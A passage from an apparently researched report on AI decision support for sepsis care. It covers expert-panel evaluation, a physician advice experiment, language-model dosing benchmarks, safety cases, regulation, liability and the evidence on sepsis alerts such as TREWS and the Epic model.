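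Sivaraman and colleagues used this approach in their October 2026 study of the twelve-plan recommender. They wrote descriptions of six difficult patients from MIMIC-IV, adding details from the medical notes, such as examination findings and scans. Five intensive-care doctors with 15 to 22 years of experience then rated 14 to 16 possible treatments for each patient without seeing the tool's advice. The scale ran from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). If the ratings for a treatment were within three points of each other, its score was the median. If they were further apart, the panel discussed the treatment and agreed on a score. The treatments with the highest score for a patient counted as optimal.

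Even very experienced doctors often disagreed widely, so the panel had to discuss 28 of the 88 treatments. Up to four treatments tied for the top score for a patient, and in at least one case the top score was only 5, meaning somewhat likely to help.

A panel can identify poor decisions, but it would also mark down a recommender for suggesting a treatment that is better than experts believe. The method therefore suits tools that aim to help ordinary doctors decide as well as experts do. It is much less suited to the AI Clinician, which was originally meant to improve on expert practice.

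### A good average score that failed in complex cases

Before involving other doctors, Sivaraman and colleagues tested the recommender on the past records of 6,928 patients it had not trained on. Using weighted importance sampling, they estimated that its policy would score 2.97 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). A policy gained 15 points if a patient survived and lost 15 if the patient died, with small adjustments for changes in the SOFA score. If the whole gain came from survival and later rewards were not discounted, it would mean about ten fewer deaths per 100 patients, which is suspiciously large, as the AI Clinician's gain was.

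The researchers then looked separately at complex patients, using four definitions of complexity. A patient counted as complex under a definition if it applied in at least a fifth of their time windows.

| Patients | Number | Tool's score minus doctors' (95% interval) | Change in the gap compared with other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,928 | 2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) | |
| Abnormal results in at least five of eight groups of tests | 1,465 | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) | −6.00 (p = 0.026) |
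| Plausible treatments that differ widely | 2,767 | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) | −4.83 (p = 0.026) |
| Four or more plausible treatments | 1,104 | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) | −4.78 (p = 0.09) |
| SOFA score of 10 or more | 1,819 | 2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) | −0.14 (p = 0.94) |

The tool's advantage disappeared in three of the four groups. The intervals for those groups all include zero, so the results show no sign of a benefit but don't show that the tool was worse than the doctors. In patients with high SOFA scores, the estimated gain was close to the overall figure, which suggests that the difficulty came from conflicting signs and options rather than from severe illness itself.

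The recommender relies on similar past patients, and there may be few for someone with an unusual combination of problems. The scoring method, which depends on agreement with doctors, is also weaker for such patients. The recommender's vasopressor choice matched the doctor's 90.5% of the time overall, but only 74.6% of the time in patients with many plausible treatments.

The average score therefore comes mostly from straightforward patients, for whom a recommender has the least to offer.

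### Advice for 228 physicians

Sivaraman and colleagues next tested whether doctors could use this imperfect advice. Between October and December 2025, 228 American intensive-care physicians completed an online experiment. More than nine in ten had worked in intensive care for at least five years. Each judged four to six of the difficult patients, spending a median of 106 seconds on each, and chose a treatment for the next four hours. The researchers randomly assigned every physician to one of three kinds of advice:

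- a single recommended treatment, the one with the lowest estimated risk of death
- two or three options to consider, with lower estimated risks than the others
- one to three options to avoid, with the highest estimated risks

The physicians saw no advice for one randomly chosen patient, and their decisions for that patient served as the comparison. Earlier research had suggested that less directive advice would give doctors more room to think and so protect them from bad recommendations.

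| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| Single recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Without advice, the physicians chose an optimal treatment in fewer than half of the cases. Their choices also varied widely, with an average of 7.7 different treatments chosen for the same patient. A doctor who always followed the tool's single recommendation would have done worse, choosing an optimal treatment in under a third of cases. This is consistent with the tool's poor results on past records of complex patients.

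None of the three kinds of advice led to significantly better or worse decisions than no advice. The single recommendation came closest, with an odds ratio of 1.69 against no advice (95% interval 1.10 to 2.58), where a value above 1 favours the advice, but the p-value was 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons. The only significant difference was that physicians given a single recommendation made better decisions than those given options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, p = 0.002).

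Much of the gap between 31.8% and 56.3% comes from the doctors' own judgement, since a physician who ignored the advice completely would be expected to score 47.1%. Seeing the recommendation therefore added about nine percentage points, if it added anything.

The researchers had planned to analyse the panel's full seven-point scores, but switched to the share of optimal choices because it is easier to interpret. On the planned analysis, the single recommendation's odds ratio against no advice was only 1.22 (0.89 to 1.67). They had chosen the sample size to detect an odds ratio of 1.8, so the study was too small to confirm or rule out an effect as small as 1.22. One alternative analysis, which counted slightly lower-rated treatments as good enough and adjusted for the quality of the advice, found a significant benefit. Because it was one of several variants, that result needs to be tested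 in a larger study before anyone relies on it.

### How doctors improved poor advice

To see what the physicians did with the advice, the researchers placed all the treatments on a grid, with fluid choices along one side and vasopressor choices along the other. A neighbouring treatment differed from the recommended one by one step in either fluid or vasopressor, but not both. For example, if the tool recommended up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, the same amount of fluid with one vasopressor was a neighbour.

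Physicians shown a single recommendation chose the exact treatment it named in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% among physicians without advice. The increase did not differ significantly when the advice was poor, so the physicians showed some over-reliance.

Physicians used neighbouring treatments more selectively. When the advice was good, the share choosing a neighbour fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. When the advice was poor, it rose from 25.5% to 38.8%. That rise alone was not significant (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two shifts was. Sivaraman and colleagues call this advice adaptation, in which a physician sees a recommendation that doesn't fit, reconsiders the patient, and moves part of the way towards it. Physicians tended to accept the fluid part of the recommendation and change the vasopressor part.

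One of the patients was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection, a mean blood pressure of 61 mm Hg and faint crackles in her lungs after a litre of fluid. The share of physicians who chose to add a vasopressor only if she didn't respond to fluid was 24 percentage points higher with the single recommendation than without advice. The tool's options did not include such a conditional plan.

When the advice was poor, the odds that a neighbouring treatment was optimal were 48 times the odds for one further away (95% interval 14 to 173). In these six cases, the best treatment was often one step from a poor recommendation, which explains why adapting the advice worked. The result therefore depended heavily on the tool being nearly right. Had it been wrong by three steps, moving part of the way towards its recommendation could have made decisions worse. Physicians who compromise between their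 own plan and the tool's would produce some of the same pattern without judging the advice, much as the doctors in the simulated ward drifted towards unsafe doses.

The options were less useful. Physicians given options to consider chose one of them much more often than unaided physicians did, both when the advice was good (57.2% against 29.7%) and when it was poor (17.8% against 1.8%). One physician wrote that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Options to avoid had little effect when the warnings were right, because few physicians would have chosen those treatments anyway. When the tool warned against a treatment that the panel rated highly, the share of physicians choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. In written comments, 23 physicians said they would rather know what to do than what not to do.

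Sivaraman and colleagues think the single recommendation worked best because it was simple and let physicians focus on the patient. Physicians who received that recommendation were more likely to report that the tool had made them second-guess their plan. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers added the analysis of neighbouring treatments after collecting the data, and it divides six cases into even smaller groups.

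The study also can't show how the same advice would affect routine care, because all six patients were complex. The physicians were mostly academic lung specialists who had agreed to take part in research on AI. They made one decision about a written case and couldn't examine the patient or see how the treatment worked. The study used the panel's opinion as its outcome rather than survival.

### Language models as advisers

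Large language models could in principle take clinical notes into account and explain their advice in ordinary medical language. Early tests mostly compared their answers with guidelines or with doctors' decisions. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Medical Information Generated by ChatGPT and Gemini* (2025), seven intensive-care physicians scored two models' answers to 18 questions from the 2021 sepsis guideline, without knowing which model wrote each answer. *Comparing Clinical Expertise and Chat-GPT in the Management of Septic Shock* (Bohra, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-4 with physicians on 50 past cases of septic shock and severe pneumonia. An adviser needs to know the guideline, but that is not enough to choose the later doses.

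*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* reports a test in which several models chose fluid and vasopressor doses for 725 patients from MIMIC-IV. The researchers counted how often the choices followed rules taken from the guideline and how often they were extreme underdoses or overdoses. Their own system, SepsisAgent, simulates a patient's response before prescribing.

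| Source of the doses | Followed the guideline rules | Extreme underdoses | Extreme overdoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' actual doctors | 94.8% | 0.35% | 0.19% |
| AI Clinician | 87.2% | 0.53% | 2.34% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 90.6% | 0.72% | 1.57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 96.7% | 0.09% | 1.62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.8% | 0.19% | 0.41% |
| SepsisAgent | 98.0% | 0.08% | 0.14% |

The general-purpose models in the test recommended extreme overdoses 2 to 14 times as often as doctors gave them. SepsisAgent did slightly better than the doctors. Its high score on the guideline rules is unsurprising because its training penalised breaking them, but its training did not include the dose limits.

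Access to the patient simulator did not reliably help the other models. With the simulator and a summary of the guideline, o3's rate of extreme overdoses fell from 1.57% to 0.24%, but with the simulator alone, the estimated value of Gemini 3 Flash's policy fell by half on one measure. The researchers found that models could rely too heavily on a simulated short-term improvement.

*RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) scored language models against the judgments of five senior intensive-care physicians who knew how each case had ended. The physicians reviewed the full stays of 94 patients and labelled 930 half-hour periods with the actions that would have helped and those that risked harm. The models saw only what was known at the time. GPT-5.4, working with a memory system built for intensive care, covered 53% of the helpful actions in its top five recommendations, but 47.3% of its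 recommendations matched actions the physicians had flagged as risky. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the whole record up to that point, had 13.7% of its recommendations flagged but covered only 15% of the helpful actions. The models also tended to keep an early interpretation of a patient after later evidence contradicted it. Doctors make this mistake too, so a second opinion from such a model may fail when a doctor most needs it.

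The physicians rated 5.2% of the actions taken by the patients' real doctors as potentially harmful. This figure can't be compared directly with the models' because the physicians flagged risky actions separately from rating what doctors did. The benchmark also covers all of intensive care, not just sepsis. Software decided whether a recommendation matched a flagged action by comparing their meaning, so some sensible advice may have counted as harmful. Even so, 47% is far too high for a busy doctor to filter out the harmful advice safely.

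Another risk, Pei and colleagues warn, is that doctors can mistake a fluent justification written together with a recommendation for evidence that the treatment works. In their own system, a separate language model writes the reasons only after the program has fixed the dose, so the text can't influence the choice. The reasons help a doctor check the dose against the patient's readings, but they don't describe how the program chose it. Even convincing reasons show only that the dose can be defended, and many doses the program rejected could be defended too.

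These tests score the language models alone, and it is hard to find a published experiment comparing the sepsis doses doctors set with and without a language model's advice. Researchers in other specialties have run such comparisons. For example, *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial comparing care assisted by a language model with usual care for complex heart patients. A similar trial in sepsis would be harder to run because the advice would have to change every few hours as the patient responded.

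## Moving a tool to the bedside: live data, safety checks and approval

Tests on written cases and simulated wards leave out the hospital's own computers, where readings can arrive late or not at all. Zhao recommends that developers start with simulation and tests in other hospitals, then move to silent running (where clinicians don't see the tool's output), limited decision support and finally a controlled study. Developers should need more evidence when a wrong action does harm quickly and can't be undone, as with a vasopressor dose.

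| Step | What happens | What would stop the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Live feed | The software reads the hospital record as staff fill it in | Missing or late readings, outages, slow answers |
| Shadow mode | The tool runs on current patients, but the doctors treating them don't see its output | Doses that independent doctors judge clearly wrong |
| Hazard analysis | Developers and clinicians list dangerous situations and check the advice in each | Dangerous advice that retraining or fixed limits can't remove |
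| Supervised use | Doctors at the bedside see the advice and decide | Doctors ignore good advice or accept bad advice |
| Controlled trial | Researchers compare patients treated with and without the tool | No benefit, or harm |

The steps can overlap. Public documents cover the AI Clinician developers' work on the first four, starting with Imperial College London's 2018 announcement that they planned to try the system in UK hospitals, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

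### Live data and shadow mode

A live record is missing results that will be added later. In MIMIC-III, the time attached to a laboratory result is usually when staff took the sample. If a nurse draws blood at 11:30 and the lactate result comes back at 12:20, the training table puts that result in the 08:00 to 12:00 window. A tool running at noon has only the previous result, perhaps six hours old. It would still assign the patient a state and recommend a dose, so the developers have to test it on the record as it stood at each decision.

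The developers planned to start with records of past British patients. HDR UK's *Retrospective Validation of the AI Clinician Algorithm for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, an entry in a register of health-data projects, shows that Komorowski's team had approval in December 2021 to test the system on records from Imperial's hospitals and retrain it on them. The entry lists no results.

The next study, XP1, would run the tool in shadow mode, without showing its results to the doctors on duty. According to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, the official UK summary, an ethics committee gave a favourable opinion in January 2022. The team planned to run the tool in two National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run public hospitals, and have off-duty intensive-care doctors review the same patients. According to MedPath's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician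 Decision Support System*, a copy of the trial registration, each doctor would set a fluid rate and a vasopressor rate, see the tool's doses, set the rates again, and score the tool's doses on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The team would also record how often essential readings were available and how often the system froze or dropped out.

The planned size was 15 patients, which is enough to find a broken data feed but too few to learn much about rare dangers. If none of the 15 received a dangerous recommendation, the true rate could still be as high as 18% of patients (0.82¹⁵ is about 0.05).

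Shadow mode also cannot test the tool in the conditions its own advice would produce, however many patients the study includes. Suppose the tool recommends norepinephrine at 0.1 μg/kg/min and the doctor gives 0.3. Four hours later, the patient's blood pressure reflects the doctor's dose, and the tool's next recommendation starts from that pressure. Zhao raises the same problem for any policy that departs far from past practice, because it can lead patients into states where nobody has tested it.

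In the registration, the developers also said they hoped to reduce mortality by 10% in relative terms, saving over 1,000 lives a year in the UK. That benefit is much smaller than the estimate in the 2018 paper, which implied that almost all patients would survive.

### The 2022 safety case

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Festor and colleagues began building one for the AI Clinician with a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), which links each danger to a requirement that the software must meet. They compared the tool with doctors on four kinds of hazardous choice, which were giving too little or too much of each treatment. The table gives the doctors' record over 984,269 decision points from MIMIC-III.

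| Hazardous choice | Times the situation arose | Times doctors made the choice |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour, with mean blood pressure below 55 mm Hg | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Top vasopressor dose (over 0.65 μg/kg/min), with pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid, with low blood pressure and low pressure in the large veins | 661 | 356 (54%) |
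| Top fluid dose (over 240 mL an hour), with normal blood pressure, high pressure in the large veins and more than 10 litres accumulated | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The AI Clinician's small advantage over the doctors held when Festor and colleagues tried a range of blood-pressure thresholds. But nearly three-quarters of the doctors' hazardous choices were of the type in the top row, where the label "hazardous" is least certain, partly because doctors disagree about where low blood pressure begins. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that, despite a rule meant to exclude them, the data will have included some dying patients whose low pressure doctors had deliberately left untreated.

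When the team retrained the tool, they set the penalty for each hazardous choice at 30 points by trial and error. The new version recommended low doses of vasopressor more often than the original and made hazardous choices slightly less often.

A penalty discourages a dangerous dose without ruling it out. If survival scores +100 and death −100, as in the original system, a program will recommend a hazardous dose despite a 30-point penalty whenever the dose seems to raise the chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points (0.15 × 200 = 30). A few patients who survived by chance can create a gap that large. Zhao therefore advises developers not to rely on large negative rewards alone to prevent treatments that should never be given. A fixed limit on the tool's output would be stricter, but it would also block suitable recommendations for the occasional patient, such as one with a brain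 injury, who needs an unusually high pressure.

Festor and colleagues report that making the tool safer reduced its performance only slightly. They estimated a value of 90 for the retrained policy, 99.5 for the original and 0 for the doctors. On the original scale of −100 to 100, a value of 0 would mean that about half of the doctors' patients died, and 99.5 would mean that almost no patients would die under the original policy. Neither figure is believable, so the estimates can't show that the retrained tool kept whatever benefit the original had.

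The team called their work "necessary but not sufficient by itself". They had not covered other hazards, such as giving fluid to a patient with heart failure, and they left field testing for later.

### What formal verification can prove

Festor and colleagues counted hazardous advice among recorded patients, so they could have missed bad recommendations for rare conditions. Formal verification checks every state a patient could reach under a policy and calculates exact probabilities. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied this method to the public test bed that Choudhary and colleagues built from the AI Clinician's patient model.

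Gross illustrates the principle with a toy model. One treatment has a 30% chance of leading straight to survival and a 70% chance of leading to an intermediate state, where 80% of patients survive. Its survival rate is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. The alternative has a 60% chance of leading to death and a 40% chance of leading to the intermediate state, so its survival rate is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Every policy in this model has a survival rate between 32% and 86%, and these limits can be calculated without simulating patients.

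In the sepsis test bed, the same calculation gave limits on survival of 63.3% and 87.5%, and showed that at least 44% of patients would pass through states with SOFA scores in the top quarter, whatever the treatment. Gross then trained a neural network that reached the upper limit, so its policy could not be improved on survival, the usual measure.

Gross also removed the network's inputs one at a time and recalculated survival. Removing the fluid dose from the previous four hours lowered survival the most, and a separate test ranked that dose as the most influential input in 93.4% of states. The policy seems to set the next dose mainly from the last one and to give little weight to the patient's condition. Lu and colleagues had found that leaving past doses out is dangerous, but relying on them this heavily is also risky, because equally sick patients could get quite different advice in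 hospitals with different fluid habits.

Verification could strengthen a safety case. A developer could calculate the exact probability that a policy withholds vasopressors from a patient in a low-blood-pressure state, and a result of zero would cover every state in the model, however rare. A hospital could reasonably require this calculation for each of Festor and colleagues' four hazards.

However, the proof applies only to the model, whose probabilities come from the old Boston records and their hidden confounding. The labels describe the average patient in each state, so a patient with a blood pressure of 50 may be in a state labelled normal. The lower limit shows how unrealistic the model can be. Doctors who withheld treatment from every patient in shock would surely lose more than 37% of their patients, but the model includes only the results of treatments that doctors thought worth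 giving.

During training, Gross used a "shield", a filter that replaces forbidden actions. It replaced any treatment that was not optimal for survival in the model, so a clinically dangerous treatment could pass as "safe" if it scored highly in the model. The method also requires a policy that depends only on the patient's current state, so developers must include the previous dose in that state if they want to verify a limit on sudden vasopressor changes. Gross presents the work as a demonstration and warns against using its results to guide care.

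### The bedside study

The developers registered a further study, XP2, in early 2023. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the plan. The tool would run in real time on dedicated computers beside patients in four intensive-care units, three at Imperial College Healthcare and one at University College London Hospitals. Patients had to be within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis and have no limits on their treatment. Only senior trainees and consultants would use it, and nurses would take part in later studies.

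Each time, the doctor would record whether the dose seemed appropriate, too high or too low, whether they would change their prescription because of it, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it. In the simulated ward, doctors had stopped most unsafe doses when asked a similar question. The team would also log delays, crashes and missing data. XP2 had a target of 64 participants and no comparison group, so it could test whether the system was workable but not whether it helped patients. Its stated purpose was to prepare for a large randomised trial.

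Neither study's registration shows how it ended. DecenTrialz's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* lists XP1's status as "unknown". The study was due to end in August 2024, and its entry was last updated in October 2023. *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the registration retrieved in June 2026, also lists that study's status as unknown. XP2 was due to end in June 2023, and the team had not updated the entry since the day the study was due to start. The registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, uses this label when a study has passed its completion date and nobody has confirmed its status for two years.

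The same group has published its experiments with doctors on computers and in the simulated ward, but it is hard to find any published results from XP1 or XP2. The group's page, Imperial College London's *Translational AI in Critical Care*, calls safety assurance "one of the many hurdles" that slow such tools down, and reports no bedside results. The funding may have run out, the data feed may have been too unreliable, or the papers may be unwritten, so the missing results don't show that the tool failed. But eight years after the announcement, an outsider can't tell whether a doctor has ever seen the AI Clinician's advice beside a real patient, and a hospital considering a similar tool can't learn from anything that went wrong.

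### American rules for advice in an emergency

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. Two concern the data it handles, and exclude software that analyses medical images, for example. The other two matter most for a tool that recommends treatment. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, the software must support or provide recommendations to a health professional, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

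The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding. The agency issued it on 6 January and replaced it with a new version on 29 January. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), written between the two, found that the FDA remained wary of software for time-critical decisions. The agency reasons that a doctor in a hurry can't review the basis for the advice and may just accept it, a tendency called automation bias. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA moved this objection from the condition on recommendations to the condition on independent review but kept the same overall approach.

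The FDA hasn't defined "time-critical". Choosing a vasopressor dose for a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing almost certainly qualifies, but deciding whether to give a diuretic to a patient who has been stable since yesterday may not. A tool that advises on both would probably count as a device because of the emergency decisions, so a developer might have a simpler regulatory path if the tool were limited to patients who are recovering.

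Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA's only source for automation bias is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The criticism of the source is fair, but the experiments with intensive-care doctors provide better evidence of automation bias in sepsis treatment. Unsafe recommendations shifted the doctors' prescriptions, and incorrect warnings led them away from good treatments.

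In its 2026 guidance, the FDA makes some allowance for software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but according to National Law Review, it doesn't explain how it will judge this. Several treatments are usually reasonable in sepsis, so a tool that recommends a single dose would have trouble qualifying. However, this format came closest to improving physicians' decisions in the October 2026 experiment.

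The AI Clinician would also struggle with independent review even when doctors have time for it, because its explanation does not include a reason for the dose. A tool that bases its recommendations on similar patients has a better case, because a doctor can see how many of them received each treatment and how many died. If a tool fails any condition, its maker needs the FDA's authorisation before selling it. The review takes longer if no comparable device is already on the market.

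### European rules

The European Union has no equivalent exemption for advice that a doctor can check. Its medical device regulation covers software that informs treatment decisions and sets the risk class by the worst harm a wrong decision could cause. Software belongs in class III, the highest, if that harm could be death or irreversible injury, and in class IIb if it could be a serious deterioration in health. The manufacturer of a tool that doses vasopressors in septic shock would struggle to justify a lower class. An independent body must examine the clinical evidence and the manufacturer's quality system before the product goes on sale. A hospital that builds a tool only for its own patients can avoid this review under certain conditions, but it must still meet the safety requirements.

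The EU's AI Act adds to the rules for medical devices. It classes AI as high-risk when it is a medical device that needs independent assessment, and it requires risk management, suitable training data, automatic logs and effective human oversight. As passed in 2024, the act applied these requirements to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. In late 2026, developers therefore had to meet the device rules while preparing for the AI rules. A tool trained on data from one American hospital could have difficulty meeting the requirement for suitable data.

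Britain, where the AI Clinician was to be studied, has its own rules for medical devices. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician*, a page on the project behind the safety case, lists a review of UK and US requirements among the project's aims and says the project would help establish general rules for this kind of tool.

### Who answers for a bad outcome

If the doctors of the woman recovering from bypass surgery had followed the AI Clinician's advice to give her more fluid and a vasopressor, and she had died with fluid in her lungs, her family could have asked why the doctors departed from ordinary care based on data from six past patients. If another doctor rejected advice to start a vasopressor and the patient died, the hospital's logs would record both the software's advice and the doctor's decision to dismiss it.

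Courts generally ask whether a doctor acted as a reasonable colleague would have. While no guideline endorses these tools, a doctor who gives an ordinary dose against the software's advice is probably easier to defend than one who follows it and gives an unusual dose. The legally safest course is then to follow the tool only when it recommends what the doctor would have done anyway. Courts have had little chance to test this because so few of these tools are in use.

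In a Shared CAIRE project on how decision-support tools affect clinicians, the participating clinicians and patient actors all agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. The team concluded that clinicians must stay free to decide for themselves. The participants' view doesn't show how a court would rule, but expecting to be liable can be enough to put doctors off an unfamiliar tool.

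In *Artificial intelligence in health care*, Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) use the AI Clinician to argue that responsibility for harm should not fall on the doctor alone. People usually hold someone accountable for a decision that the person controlled and understood. A doctor who follows a recommender has less control and understanding, since the developers chose the reward, the data and the states. They therefore want developers and safety engineers included when anyone assigns responsibility for harm. The counterargument is that only the doctor sees the patient and can refuse the dose. That is reasonable when an error is obvious, but much less so when the dose looks ordinary and the fault lies in the training data.

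A revised EU directive on product liability shifts some of the liability towards developers. It treats software as a product, so a patient injured by a defect can claim compensation from the maker without proving negligence. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It doesn't release the doctor or the hospital from their own duties, and it doesn't apply in Britain or the United States. Before supervised use begins, a hospital can at least agree in writing with the developer on who will pay for harm from a faulty recommendation, and tell its doctors what they need to record when they override the tool.

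## Looking for effects on patients

Even a safe, approved tool in daily use may not save anyone. A correct output can save a patient only if it gives the doctor new information, staff see it in time, they change the treatment, and the change improves the patient's chances.

Take 1,000 invented patients with sepsis and an alert that is right about all of them. Doctors already suspect sepsis in 600. Staff open the alert in time for 300 of the other 400, and give antibiotics earlier to 200 of those. If earlier antibiotics lower each patient's risk of death by two percentage points, the alert saves four people:

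1,000 × 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.67 × 0.02 = 4

Mortality falls by 0.4 points, even though the alert was never wrong. A recommender has to get through the same four steps, and the last is harder because doctors agree that sepsis needs antibiotics but disagree about how much fluid to give. Most of the evidence on real patients concerns alerts, because hospitals have used them for years.

### Alerts that repeat what doctors suspect

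The Epic Sepsis Model is an alert built into Epic's hospital records software. When researchers tested it on data recorded before patients had received any treatment or medical tests, it was no more accurate than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The October 2026 commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives the model's score as 87% on all the data, 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. The commentary presents these scores as shares of high-risk patients identified, but they are probably the share of pairs in which the model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without, since a coin toss would score 50% on that measure.

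A blood culture order is a sign that a doctor already suspects a serious infection, so a model with access to the order can predict sepsis well without giving the doctor any new information.

The model also did poorly in an outside test on 38,455 hospital stays. The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, correctly left 83% of the other patients unflagged, and was right in 12% of its alerts. These figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The model would flag 22 of them, miss 44, and flag 159 patients without sepsis. A nurse would have to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, so most of the warnings may never have reached the second step.

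### The dispute over TREWS

The best-known positive result comes from TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed and tested in five hospitals. It puts a note giving the reasons for concern in the corner of the patient's record, and doctors can keep working without responding to it. Doctors evaluated 89% of the alerts, according to Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent*. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that staff at one of the hospitals had previously used a cruder alert that popped up whenever a patient met a few fixed criteria.

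The headline figure compares patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert nobody confirmed in that time, so it doesn't measure the difference between using TREWS and not using it. The system had flagged all 6,877 patients, who had sepsis, before anyone started antibiotics. There were 4,220 in the first group and 2,657 in the second. After adjustment for severity and other factors, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

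Doctors decided for themselves when to confirm an alert. A doctor who already suspects sepsis will confirm quickly and also treat quickly, with or without the software. A slow response may be due to a crowded department or a patient who is hard to diagnose, and either can make death more likely.

Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, simulated an alert that fired at random to show how large this distortion could be. They used past records from emergency departments in two health systems and set the time of each patient's alert by repeated coin flips. They then put 60% of the patients who already had a raised lactate result (above 1 mmol/L) into a simulated study group and everyone else into a control group.

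| | Pretend study group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| First health system: deaths in hospital | 3.3% | 6.4% |
| First health system: median time to antibiotics | 2.2 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Second health system: deaths in hospital | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Second health system: median time to antibiotics | 1.7 hours | 3.3 hours |

The coin flips could not have affected any patient's outcome, because all the patients had already been treated. The difference in deaths remained after the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and SOFA score, and disappeared only when they adjusted for whether a lactate result was available.

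Adams, Henry and Saria (2022), in *Addressing the ‘coin flip model’ and the role of ‘process of care’*, replied that real doctors would ignore a random alert, and that the critics had offered no evidence that doctors respond as the exercise assumed. They also repeated their analysis with the missing information added, including how busy the unit was and whether staff had ordered tests or fluid before the alert.

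| Ordered before the alert | Confirmed within 3 hours | Not confirmed within 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate test | 73.6% | 64.6% |
| Blood culture | 70.1% | 51.4% |
| Fluid | 55.6% | 47.7% |

The groups differed in the direction the critics had predicted, but by much less than in the coin-flip exercise. The estimated reduction in mortality shrank from 3.3 to 2.7 percentage points (1.1 to 4.5) and remained statistically significant.

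The reply answers the charge that the result was wholly an illusion, but it can't rule out confounding by suspicions of sepsis that doctors never recorded. This kind of hidden confounding also affects treatment recommenders. Both sides had a commercial interest. Two of the critics had co-founded a start-up, and Saria founded Bayesian Health, which sells TREWS.

According to the figures in the reply, staff had ordered a blood culture before the alert for 63% of the 6,877 patients, so for most patients somebody was already looking for an infection. The alert may still have helped some of them, because a doctor can order a culture without thinking of sepsis.

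In April 2026, Bayesian Health received permission to sell the alert in the United States. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* repeats the 18% figure and describes flags up to 48 hours before a clinician suspects sepsis. The clearance letter from the FDA (2026) covers a narrower claim, that the software helps to detect sepsis or predict it within 24 hours, alongside the clinician's own assessment. The agency cleared the software as substantially equivalent to an earlier device, which doesn't mean that it lowers mortality. The 115 inputs include medications, procedures and requests for specialist advice, all of which can reflect what doctors already suspect. A hospital considering the software should ask how well it performs on data from before the first blood culture.

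### Comparing hospitals before and after an alert

Other researchers compare patients treated before a hospital switched on an alert with those treated afterwards. COMPOSER, a deep-learning alert, notifies nurses in emergency departments at the University of California, San Diego. After the hospitals introduced it, the in-hospital death rate among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, and the share who received all the recommended early treatments rose by 5 points, according to the review *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*.

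Other changes over the same period, such as staff training or a milder winter, could also have contributed. An alert can also change how many patients are counted as having sepsis. Suppose a hospital has 100 recognised cases and 20 deaths. An alert then prompts staff to test more people, and they find 25 more patients with milder sepsis, two of whom die. Mortality among patients with recognised sepsis falls from 20% to 17.6%, even though nobody's chance of survival has changed.

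*An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* compares 97,559 stays on Lausanne University Hospital wards in a sepsis programme with 25,851 stays on other wards. Staff in the programme used a standard treatment pathway and dashboards that showed how well each ward was doing. An algorithm called HERACLES supplied the data by sorting past patients into confirmed, possible and ruled-out sepsis. Deaths among patients flagged by HERACLES fell only on the wards in the programme, which makes a hospital-wide trend an unlikely explanation. But HERACLES informed staff about the quality of their care instead of warning them about individual patients. It was also one part of a larger programme, so the result is evidence for the programme as a whole.

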